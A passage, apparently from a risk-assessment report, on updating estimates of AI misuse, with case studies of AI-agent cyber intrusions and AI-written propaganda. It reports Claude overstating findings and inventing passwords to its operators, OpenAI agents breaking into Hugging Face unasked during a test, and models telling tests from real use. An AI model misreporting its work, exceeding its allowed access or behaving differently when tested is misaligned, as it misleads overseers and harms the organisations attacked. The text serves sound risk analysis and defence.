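| Lower the likelihood | A realistic test finds little or no benefit | Novices in the eight-week laboratory trial did no better on the main measure with language models than without them |
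| Narrow Y | X is much better at one part of Y than at the rest | Red-teamers think a system could help people exploit software flaws, and performance tests find it is best at one class of flaw in web applications |
| Change the expected actor | The people who misuse the technology are not the ones in the threat model | In the 1980s, US analysts worried about what the Soviet Union would do with public encryption code, but the users who mattered were criminals hiding their activities |
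| Add a new Y | People use X for a harm that was not on the list | Terrorists whom the assessor expected to ask for chemical recipes use a chatbot to plan the time and place of an attack |
| Replace a proxy task | Results on the proxy are a poor guide to the real task | Anthropic plans to retire a DNA-design test because it doubts that the results show whether the designs would work |

The examples of software flaws, encryption and terrorists come from Goldstein and Sastry; the software and terrorist examples are hypothetical. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that analysts often misjudge an adversary through "mirroring", or assuming that other people will misuse a system as the analysts themselves would. For example, a government analyst who thinks about espionage all day may well see encryption as a tool for spies.

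The encryption case calls for two separate revisions. The discovery that criminals used encryption was a reason to add them to the list of actors, but it was not evidence about the Soviet Union. The reason to lower the estimate for the Soviet Union was that the feared break-ins did not happen. An assessor who simply replaced the Soviet Union with criminals would have been right partly by luck.

Narrowing Y can mislead in a similar way. If a system is best at one class of software flaw, that class deserves more testing, and Goldstein and Sastry expect the finding to lead to a new round of plausibility tests. The other classes should stay on the list, each with the likelihood its own results support, because the finding doesn't make them safe.

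### How much to change a belief

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a criminal group is misusing X. A year passes and nobody reports a case. How far the estimate should fall depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that any misuse by this group would have come to light during the year.

If 300 of 1,000 such groups misuse X and the detection probability is 40%, investigators find 120 of them and miss 180. The 700 groups that do not misuse X also produce no cases, so 180 of the 880 groups with no recorded case are misusing X, or about 20%. If the detection probability is only 5%, investigators find 15 groups and miss 285, so 285 of the remaining 985 are misusing X, or about 29%.

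The general rule is an application of Bayes' theorem. If p is the earlier belief and d is the detection probability, then after a period with no recorded case:

revised belief = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Detection probability per year | After 1 year of silence | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 29% | 27% | 20% |

Ten years without reports under weak monitoring should therefore change the estimate about as much as one year without reports under good monitoring. An absence of reports is evidence against misuse only to the extent that somebody was looking in the right place and would have told the assessor what they found. If the provider would catch the group half the time but publish only one in ten of the cases it catches, an assessor relying on public reports should use a detection probability of 5% rather than 50%. If the group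 would use a downloaded model that nobody monitors, and its victims could not tell that AI was involved, the detection probability is close to zero and the estimate should stay at about 30%.

The table also assumes that each year brings a fresh chance of detection, which is often wrong because whatever hid the group in the first year may hide it in the second. Suppose the group is equally likely to use a monitored chatbot, where the provider would catch it 80% of the time, or a downloaded model, where nobody would. The average detection probability is still 40%, so a first year without a detection lowers the estimate to 20%, as before. But a second lowers it only to about 18%, rather than 13%, and later years hardly lower it further. Nearly all the remaining probability is that the group is using a downloaded model, which the chatbot provider's failure to detect it can't rule out.

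How much a reported case raises the estimate depends on how often such reports are wrong. If real misuse would produce a report 40% of the time and an innocent group would be wrongly reported 1% of the time, a report raises the estimate from 30% to about 94%. If an innocent group would be wrongly reported 10% of the time, the estimate rises only to 63%. The false-report rate is not always small, as shown when a security company mistook the university prototype for criminal ransomware.

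The same reasoning applies to tests. Hong and colleagues calculated that their laboratory trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. Suppose an assessor had thought it equally likely that the models tripled the odds or made no difference. The trial would find no significant effect 27% of the time if the models tripled the odds, and 95% of the time if they made no difference. The lack of a significant result should therefore lower the assessor's probability of a tripling from 50% to about 22%. If the alternative was a doubling, the probability should fall only to about 40%. The trial was fairly good evidence against a large effect but only weak evidence against a modest one.

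None of these numbers is more reliable than the detection probability or power used to calculate it. For most real groups the detection probability is a guess, so it is best to repeat the calculation with a high and a low value. If both results lead to the same decision, the guess does little harm. Otherwise, measuring the detection probability is probably a better use of money than waiting another year.

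### Using real cases to choose tests

Evidence from the last stage can also improve the earlier ones. A detailed example is the Google DeepMind study of attack bottlenecks mentioned earlier, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). It began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. These attempts involved tasks such as researching known software flaws, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive and finding sensitive documents in large collections.

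The researchers went from this record to a set of tests in four steps:

1. They chose seven common and damaging types of attack that seemed likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown software flaws. They also drew on Mandiant's records of break-ins and on a public list of major attacks.
2. They divided the attacks into standard stages, starting with research on the target and ending with the attacker's goal, such as copying data.
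3. They looked for the bottlenecks in these attacks.
4. They selected 50 unpublished challenges, made by the company Pattern Labs, that test the skills needed at those bottlenecks.

To check the third step, ten of Google's own security experts estimated the days of work and the money needed to repeat each stage of 13 famous attacks without AI. Preparing the malicious tools was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and accounted for about 36% of the resources on average. Researching the target was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for about 19%.

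Rodriguez and colleagues then tried the tests on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50. That score is now out of date, but the differences between types of task are still informative. The model solved 40% of the tasks that involved avoiding detection or hiding the attacker's identity, but only about 6% of those that involved exploiting flaws. Existing tests had concentrated on exploiting flaws and often neglected evasion and persistence, which means keeping access to a computer after breaking in, so a safety team that used only those tests would have measured mainly the model's weakest skill.

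The researchers suggest that the model may have done better at the evasion tasks because they required fewer long sequences of exact commands, so this result does not quite show that evasion was the greater danger. It is still a good reason to include those tasks, since a gap in the tests is a problem whatever the model's score.

The researchers compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians price each year to measure inflation. They want to estimate how much each new model reduces the cost of the same attacks. Like the basket, the set has to be updated when habits change. It also leans towards attacks that AI seemed likely to help with, so its average cost reduction would overstate the effect of AI on cyberattacks in general.

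Tests chosen from past cases reflect the biases of those cases, including the bias in Mandiant's records towards organisations that can pay for help. These tests may also miss new kinds of attack. It seems sensible to keep part of the testing budget for misuses that appear in no record, and to choose them using the methods of Stage 0.

### Projection

Even a complete record of misuse would cover only past systems and actors. Projection means using that record to draw inferences about future ones. Goldstein and Sastry warn that projection can fail because people who ignored earlier tools may adopt later ones, and because a new system may be useful for a kind of misuse that earlier systems were not.

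Adoption can change suddenly even when the technology improves steadily. In the earlier cost example, generating drafts with a language model became worthwhile once about 20% of them were usable. A model with 10% usable drafts and a later one with 18% would both lead to almost no recorded misuse, but the next model, with 26%, might spread quickly. Anyone who extended the trend in recorded cases would have predicted no misuse of that third model. Extending the trend in usable drafts would have worked better, so when a system is close to the break-even point, performance results can predict misuse better than observed use does.

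Goldstein and Sastry suggest that researchers look for regular mathematical relationships of this kind between a model's scale and its performance at a given misuse, though they doubt that anyone will find strict laws. Where there is no such relationship to extend, the usual alternative is to ask experts for forecasts. In the Delphi method, for instance, panel members give independent estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

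Such forecasts have a mixed record. Goldstein and Sastry cite expert predictions of AI performance on a mathematics test that were well below what models had achieved by 2023. They also cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers on various subjects, in which most of the papers had a success rate below 50%. A panel's median forecast is still an opinion, although training and practice can improve forecasters.

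### Forecasts of biological risk

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a 2025 study that linked forecasts to specific test results. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated how that chance would change if AI reached certain levels of ability.

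| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards on AI and on the sale of synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row included keeping leading models proprietary, protecting them against tricks that get round their refusals, and requiring companies that make genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

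OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, although most participants thought that AI would not do so until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that experts were underestimating current systems. The study therefore gives reason for caution about forecasts of AI progress, though it was also meant to show how progress would affect risk.

People who made these conditional forecasts should have raised their estimate to about 1.5% once they learned of o3's result, unless they had also learned something reassuring. The institute's next survey suggests that forecasters generally did not believe the risk was that high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe asking 77 people a similar question several months after o3's result, and the median was again 0.3%. The panel was different, and the definition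 of an outbreak was slightly broader because $1 trillion in damage also counted. The forecasters may have been reassured by new safeguards, or may have thought that a written test mattered less than the first panel had supposed. The two surveys can't separate these explanations. Asking the original panel again would have been more informative.

The second survey did ask the same people twice. Before the laboratory trial with novices had finished, the forecasters predicted its result and estimated the risk of an outbreak. Three months later, 65 of them learned the result and answered again. The median prediction for novices with language models was 27%, but the actual figure was 5.2%. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median prediction of 40%, while the superforecasters predicted 16%. These groups were small, so the ranking may not hold in another survey.

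After learning the result, 26 people lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

There were good reasons to change the forecast only slightly, even after such a surprising result. The trial tested models from mid-2025, whereas the forecast was for 2028. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. And the definition of a human-caused outbreak included accidents, such as laboratory leaks, which have little to do with whether a chatbot can help a beginner, so the fall of 0.1 percentage points isn't an estimate of how much the risk of deliberate misuse had fallen.

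The forecasts also became much closer together in the second round, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign of growing consensus. However, the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial result, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything more about biology.

The forecasters said how later results would change their estimates, which is the most useful part for a future assessor. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If half the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%. They did not expect success rates this high soon, and their median prediction for the rate with language models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Writing down such conditional estimates in advance makes it harder for people to explain away an unwelcome result. However, the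 estimates are still opinions about the link between a laboratory task and an epidemic, which no one has been able to test.

### Whether to wait for real cases

For phishing, a developer can release a system, watch what happens and respond. Critics of this approach point out that it doesn't work for a misuse that might kill 100,000 people the first time it succeeds, because the developer would observe the use too late to prevent those deaths.

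A period without an event is also very weak evidence about the risk of such rare events. Suppose an assessor thinks the annual risk of an epidemic is equally likely to be 0.3%, the baseline in the 2025 study, or 1.5%, the study's higher estimate. Ten years without an epidemic are 97% likely if the lower figure is right and 86% likely if the higher one is. Observing ten such years would raise the assessor's belief in the lower figure only from 50% to 53%.

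Failed attempts could give some warning before a success. Suppose attackers make one attempt after another, and investigators notice 5% of the failures. The chance that investigators notice at least one failure before the first success depends heavily on how hard the attack is.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of a warning before the first success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 10% | 31% |
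| 50% | 5% |

Watching for failed attempts gives quite useful warning while the attack remains difficult. If AI makes the attack much easier, most of that warning disappears when people need it most. An assessor who relies on near misses should therefore check regularly that performance tests still show a low success rate.

The usual reply to the objection is that nobody has to wait for the last stage before acting. The stages describe kinds of evidence, and a decision can rest on whichever kind is available. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers acted in this way in 2025, releasing new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers had not observed such a weapon or shown that a novice could make one.

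But if a risk we "cannot rule out", to use OpenAI's phrase, is enough to justify restrictions, a government could restrict almost any capable model, and even a search engine. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that the studies then available did not support the popular concerns about AI and biology, and calls for more rigorous ways of studying the risk. Its judgement was about the models and studies of 2024, and both have changed since, but it is still reasonable to demand evidence that a model adds to the danger.

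Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early can entrench measures that don't work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed. Their work, which Sastry helped write, is a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts. It deliberately makes no policy recommendations, and it does not say how much evidence is enough.

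In the 2025 forecasts, the safeguards reduced the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4% in a world where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. By a rough calculation, this would save an average of 850 lives a year for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If there is only a 1% chance of being in that world, the expected saving falls to 8.5 lives a year. The misuse is "plausible" in both cases, so an assessor needs performance evidence to tell them apart and to judge whether the benefit justifies the cost of the safeguards.

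This suggests that the evidence required should depend on the measure as well as on the harm. Plausibility can justify a small, reversible step, such as delaying a release by a few weeks to run more tests. A permanent ban on a useful kind of model needs much more evidence, because people lose the model's benefits and the ban may be hard to undo. Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, so the developer should have to provide more evidence of safety. For a misuse such as phishing, where each case does limited harm and people can correct mistakes, it is often reasonable to wait for signs of real use. People can still dispute whether the 1% in the calculation should be 0.01%, but further tests could change that estimate.

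Some developers try to settle these arguments in advance with "if-then" commitments, which specify the test result that will trigger a particular safeguard. A company might promise, for example, to restrict access if a laboratory trial finds that a model at least doubles novices' success rate. This prevents the company from moving the threshold after it sees the result. But the commitment is only as reliable as the test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. They also find that companies' frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one.

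### When to retest

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends continuous monitoring and the sharing of near misses in place of isolated evaluations. Monitoring is useful to an assessor only if it is clear which events should reopen a judgement. The following seem to be the most important:

- **The system changes.** The developer releases a new version, adds a tool, lowers the price or alters the safeguards.
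- **Testers find a better elicitation method.** If it raises the scores of a similar model, earlier failures by X are worth less.
- **A real case or near miss doesn't fit the threat model.** The actor, the method or the target may be new.
- **Defences change.** The hospital may start to require a physical key, or attackers may find a way round its email filter.
- **A test stops being informative.** Models may all score near the maximum, or a more realistic test may contradict it.
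- **The review date arrives.** Without a fixed date, a judgement can remain in use for years simply because nothing dramatic happened.

The assessor doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment each time. A lower price affects the cost model but not the plausibility result, while a new tool may affect both. Goldstein and Sastry note that frequent red-teaming could become expensive. To limit the expense, the assessor could run the cheap tests after every trigger and decide in advance which result would justify another experiment with people.

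### What record to keep

Many industries keep a risk register, a list of risks that gives the priority, person responsible and plan for each. Bengio and colleagues include risk registers among the methods for managing AI risk. For a staged assessment, the entries also need to show how each judgement depends on the evidence. Here is an entry for the hospital phishing example, with invented details.

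| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Is this group of fraudsters using this version of the chatbot, with safeguards on and web search off, to write phishing emails to hospitals? |
| Judgement | 30% in March 2026; 20% in March 2027 |
| Reason for the change | A year with no recorded case |
| Key assumption | A 40% chance that a case would have come to light, based on the provider's planted tests |
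| If the assumption is wrong | At 5%, the judgement would be 29% |
| Plausibility and performance results | One usable email in 20 attempts; 1 more password per 100 emails sent than with ordinary tools |
| Weakness of the proxy | The volunteers in the experiment were not criminals and had only a week to practise |
| What would reopen the question | A confirmed case, a version with web search, or a change to the hospital's filters |
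| Responsibility and review | A named person; September 2027 |

People are most likely to leave out the line on the key assumption. Without it, a later reader who learns that the provider catches only 5% of such cases could not tell that the fall from 30% to 20% was a mistake.

Assessors should keep old judgements in the record after revising them, along with the dates and the evidence available at the time. This lets people check whether an assessor's estimates tend to be too high or too low. If an assessor has given a 30% probability to each of 50 misuses, about 15 should turn out to be real. Only five confirmed cases might mean that the estimates were too high, but accurate estimates would also lead to about five confirmed cases if each real misuse had a one-in-three chance of being detected.

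## Two cases followed through every stage: computer intrusion and political influence

Evidence about a misuse rarely follows the order of the stages. In computer intrusion, spies and criminals were using AI agents against real organisations before any model had passed the most realistic test. In political influence, models did well in early persuasion experiments, but most of the campaigns that later used them reached almost no audience.

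In the intrusion case, Misuse Y means breaking into an organisation's network and taking data, with an AI agent carrying out most of the steps. In the influence case, it means using AI-generated material to change people's political views while hiding who is behind it.

### Intrusion: the evidence up to the summer of 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. It started with questions in a chat window and later used "capture the flag" problems, in which the model must find a weakness in a practice system and retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025.

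At that point, an assessor could have said that models had some of the individual skills an intruder needs. A real intrusion requires many of those skills in sequence, across several computers, and nobody had shown that a model could do that.

Two demonstrations in 2025 narrowed the gap, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The start-up XBOW built an AI tool that topped the leaderboards of companies that pay for reports of software flaws. Researchers at New York University used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, and a security company mistook their prototype for criminal ransomware. Both results made the whole attack more plausible, though skilled people had built the software around the models.

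The first strong evidence of observed use came from a criminal who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations. Jackson and colleagues report that the agent scanned thousands of remote-access points, stole data and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. The case was a reason to raise the risk estimate for criminals with little technical skill. It gave less reason to expect attacks without human direction, because Anthropic, which discovered the case, found that people had remained closely involved throughout.

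### GTG-1002 and its critics

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group and labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, describes attempts against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that its coding agent, Claude Code, had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently.

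People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from research to attack and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, compared with five to twenty minutes for the operator.

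The figure of 80 to 90% excludes much of the human effort. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, and that people had done this. In a hypothetical campaign where Claude did 180 hours of work and people did 20, Claude's share would be 90%. If people had also spent 400 hours building the software beforehand, Claude's share of the whole project would be 30%.

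Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic described these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts had several objections. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of attacking computers that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also argues that without these indicators, defenders couldn't tell whether they were victims of the campaign. Beaumont added that the attackers' methods were standard ones that existing defences could detect.

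Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had accelerated and which the group could have done with ordinary tools, the baseline for judging what AI added. She also asked how often people had intervened and how reliable the results were.

Others doubted the account itself. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researchers Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, who didn't believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could.

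Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had agreements to exchange such information. He also said the campaign was not fully automatic and estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people.

His reply deals with only part of the criticism, because private sharing helps some defenders but doesn't let independent researchers check the account. The estimate of ten people is a partial answer to Easterly, since it describes a saving in labour, but nobody measured that saving. Tentler's objection looks weaker than it did in 2025, because government testers have since seen models carry out long attacks. Those tests don't establish what an earlier version of Claude did for this group.

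Some of the report's claims are more credible than others. There is little reason to doubt that somebody used Claude in a large number of attempted intrusions, since Anthropic could see the requests. The claim that a handful succeeded is fairly credible, since Anthropic investigated them and notified the affected organisations. Exactly how autonomously Claude acted is less certain, and so is the link to the Chinese state, which rests partly on evidence that Klein said he couldn't disclose.

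CyberScoop's news article opens by wrongly reporting that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. Anthropic had reported roughly 30 targets and only a handful of breaches, so an assessor who copied CyberScoop's figure would have overstated the number of successful breaches several times over.

A careful assessor in November 2025 would therefore have moved AI-led intrusion from plausible to observed for a well-resourced group with skilled staff. There wasn't yet enough evidence to do the same for a beginner or an unsupervised attack.

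### The 32-step network range

AISI's most realistic test at the time was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, from initial research to stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

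In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Since the three complete runs took 32 steps each, the seven failures averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Looking only at average steps would therefore miss the most important change, that some runs now reached the end.

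A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The increase from three to six is weak evidence alone, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about 37% of such comparisons. But the newer version also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Together the results suggest a real improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so more than one company's models could now do it.

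AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit, so these scores understate what the models could do.

The range is easier to attack than most real targets. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain. The range has no active defenders and lacks the usual defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

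The missing alarms greatly affect how to interpret a 30% success rate. If failure has no consequences, an attacker who makes three independent attempts has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7³). If the first failure alerts the defenders and they shut the attacker out, the chance stays at 30%. Defenders might also interrupt some runs that would have succeeded, which would lower the chance below 30%.

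AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks that the attacker has already entered. It was unable to say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended networks, and it planned to add monitoring and defensive responses to future ranges.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) mentions the break-in among the causes of growing concern about autonomous systems. The incident supplied some of the missing evidence of plausibility, because it showed that AI agents could break into a real company's systems. It wasn't misuse, since nobody had asked the agents to attack the company.

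GTG-1002 broke into real organisations seven months before any model finished the simulation, even though the simulation had no defenders. To finish the simulation, a model had to complete every step on one particular network without help. GTG-1002, by contrast, used a model together with purpose-built software and human reviewers, and could try about 30 organisations and keep whatever it got from the few where the attack worked. An assessor would have been wrong to treat the simulation as either a harder or an easier version of the real misuse, because System X was different.

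AISI also measures how quickly models are improving at shorter tasks. It estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the figure was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every eight months, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

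The trend is uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the latest models complete nearly all of them even with the token limit. AISI could not tell whether the two new models had started a faster trend or were an isolated jump. For an assessor, this means a year-old negative result on intrusion has very little value.

### Intrusions in 2026

The best-documented cases of 2026 show the use of AI agents spreading to other kinds of actor. Anthropic described several in September, each with a different purpose:

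- A single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Of 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked, the activist got inside at least 14. The stolen material included about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. The activist also built a search service on which anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement.
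- Criminals believed to be affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another part of the operation, which lasted about 34 hours, AI agents did nearly all the work.
- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and obtained email records from at least eight.
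- Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations and took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

Anthropic published technical indicators for several of these cases, which partly answers the main complaint about its GTG-1002 report. Anthropic still had no comparison between what the attackers achieved and what they would have achieved without AI. Its judgement that such campaigns would previously have needed teams of people is an informed estimate of uplift, like Klein's figure of ten.

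The cases also show why an assessor should record autonomy separately from harm. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. None of the operations depended on an entirely new attack method, so the main change was how much work one person could do.

Beginners have had some success too. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an inexperienced hacker breached 14 companies while AI agents did the detailed work, though he left serious gaps of his own. In October, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) described an alleged campaign against the websites of more than 100 companies, which researchers estimated had cost about $5,000, or less than $50 per company. Such a low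 cost makes it worthwhile for criminals to attack targets they would once have ignored, but an intruder who breaches a company's website may gain much less than one who reaches its internal network.

Evidence that AI was involved can be direct or inferred. Anthropic could observe how its own model was used. Security staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, instead inferred that AI was used in a campaign against firewall devices, because the attacker's code contained redundant comments typical of AI-written programs. The inference is reasonable, but it shows only that AI helped write a tool, not whether an agent ran the attack.

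In May 2026, Google reported that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a "zero-day" exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented this. The case is therefore good evidence of intent and capability, but much weaker evidence of harm.

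On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced what it believed to be the first cyberattack run from start to finish by AI. Its investigators had found a system they called exploit_agent. The system examined software updates for signs of the flaws they fixed, wrote attacks on those flaws and carried them out without a person approving each step. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

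Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* notes that there is no verified list of victims or count of successful intrusions, and that comments in Russian are not reliable evidence of where the operator came from. A person had set the system up, and the published material doesn't show how many French sites it got into. Some coverage went further than this evidence allows, including Leclerc's (2026) *Un seuil important a été dépassé*, which told readers that an AI had hacked French sites without human involvement.

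Google's finding revises the judgement of November 2025. Klein described a system that stopped for human review before it moved to the next stage, whereas exploit_agent was built to continue. How well it worked is a separate question. Otto reports that after two flaws in the programming language PHP were repaired on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Attempts may therefore rise much faster than successes.

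Attackers don't need to build such systems themselves. On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a freely available framework that criminals had used to automate stages of an intrusion. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that some intruders obtained privileged access in less than three hours and that researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. ARTEX is a security-testing tool and some of its users may be legitimate, so the number of panels can't be treated as the number of attacks.

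Three weeks later, the New York Times reported that US officials suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX to break into systems connected to several US agencies, including the FBI. China denied the allegation, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The FBI's alert had not linked ARTEX to these breaches. Microsoft had found a China-aligned group using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, but that doesn't establish who attacked the agencies. For now, an assessor should record the case as suspected.

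*AI Hacking Incidents (2026)*, a public database, had collected 289 reported attacks by 17 November 2026 and graded the evidence that each used AI. It rated 146 as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The change in share is large and agrees with the case studies. But published reports tend to favour novel cases, which could account for part of the change, and only 57 of the 289 cases have two or more independent publishers. The direction of the trend is probably right, but the true number of attacks and their share remain unknown.

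By December 2026, an assessor could treat AI-led intrusion as an established practice among states, criminals and activists, at least against poorly defended targets. The largest gap in the evidence is at the performance stage. None of these cases includes a comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these organisations the attackers would have breached with ordinary tools.

### Influence: persuasive text and a site that adopted it

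Research on political influence began with a better baseline. Before the PPOu framework, Goldstein and four colleagues ran an experiment with 8,221 Americans, published as *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). Their baseline was articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns, and they had GPT-3, a 2020 model, write articles making the same claims.

| What participants read | Share who agreed with the claim |
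|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's article | 43.5% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for the real articles. When a person improved the instructions or discarded the weaker articles, GPT-3's articles could raise agreement as much as the real ones.

These results made the misuse plausible and gave a good first measure of performance, with real propaganda as the baseline. But the participants read the articles because researchers asked them to, and answered questions immediately afterwards. The experiment couldn't show whether anyone would choose to read such an article, still agree with it a month later or vote differently because of it.

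Evidence of observed use soon followed. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that presented itself as an American news outlet. The site began using OpenAI's technology in September 2023 and then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, people found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

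This is unusually good evidence because it connects a real operation to a measured change in its output. It also fits the prediction from Musser's cost model that propagandists would save labour by having a language model write their drafts. But the comparison is between two periods, so other changes at the site could explain some of the increase. The increase in DCWeekly's output also doesn't show that the site reached more people or changed more minds.

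### The elections of 2024

The studies published after the elections of 2024, when a large part of the world's population could vote, found that AI had much less effect than many people had expected.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the six-step framework for open models, and Arvind Narayanan found that half of 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world involved no intent to deceive, as when a candidate uses AI to translate a speech. They also judged that people could have made the deceptive material cheaply without AI, which is an argument about marginal risk. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 27 pieces of AI-generated content that spread widely during the British, French and European Parliament elections, but no good evidence that they changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the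 election-related, political and social misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its services.

An assessor who had predicted many decisive deepfakes should have lowered that estimate. The studies are weaker evidence about AI-written text, because a fake video often has visible flaws and attracts fact-checkers, whereas an article on a site like DCWeekly looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. All three sources also depended on what somebody had noticed, so by the updating rule they are strong evidence against a large number of widely seen deepfakes, which people would probably have found, but only weak evidence against campaigns in private messages.

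### Persuasion in conversation

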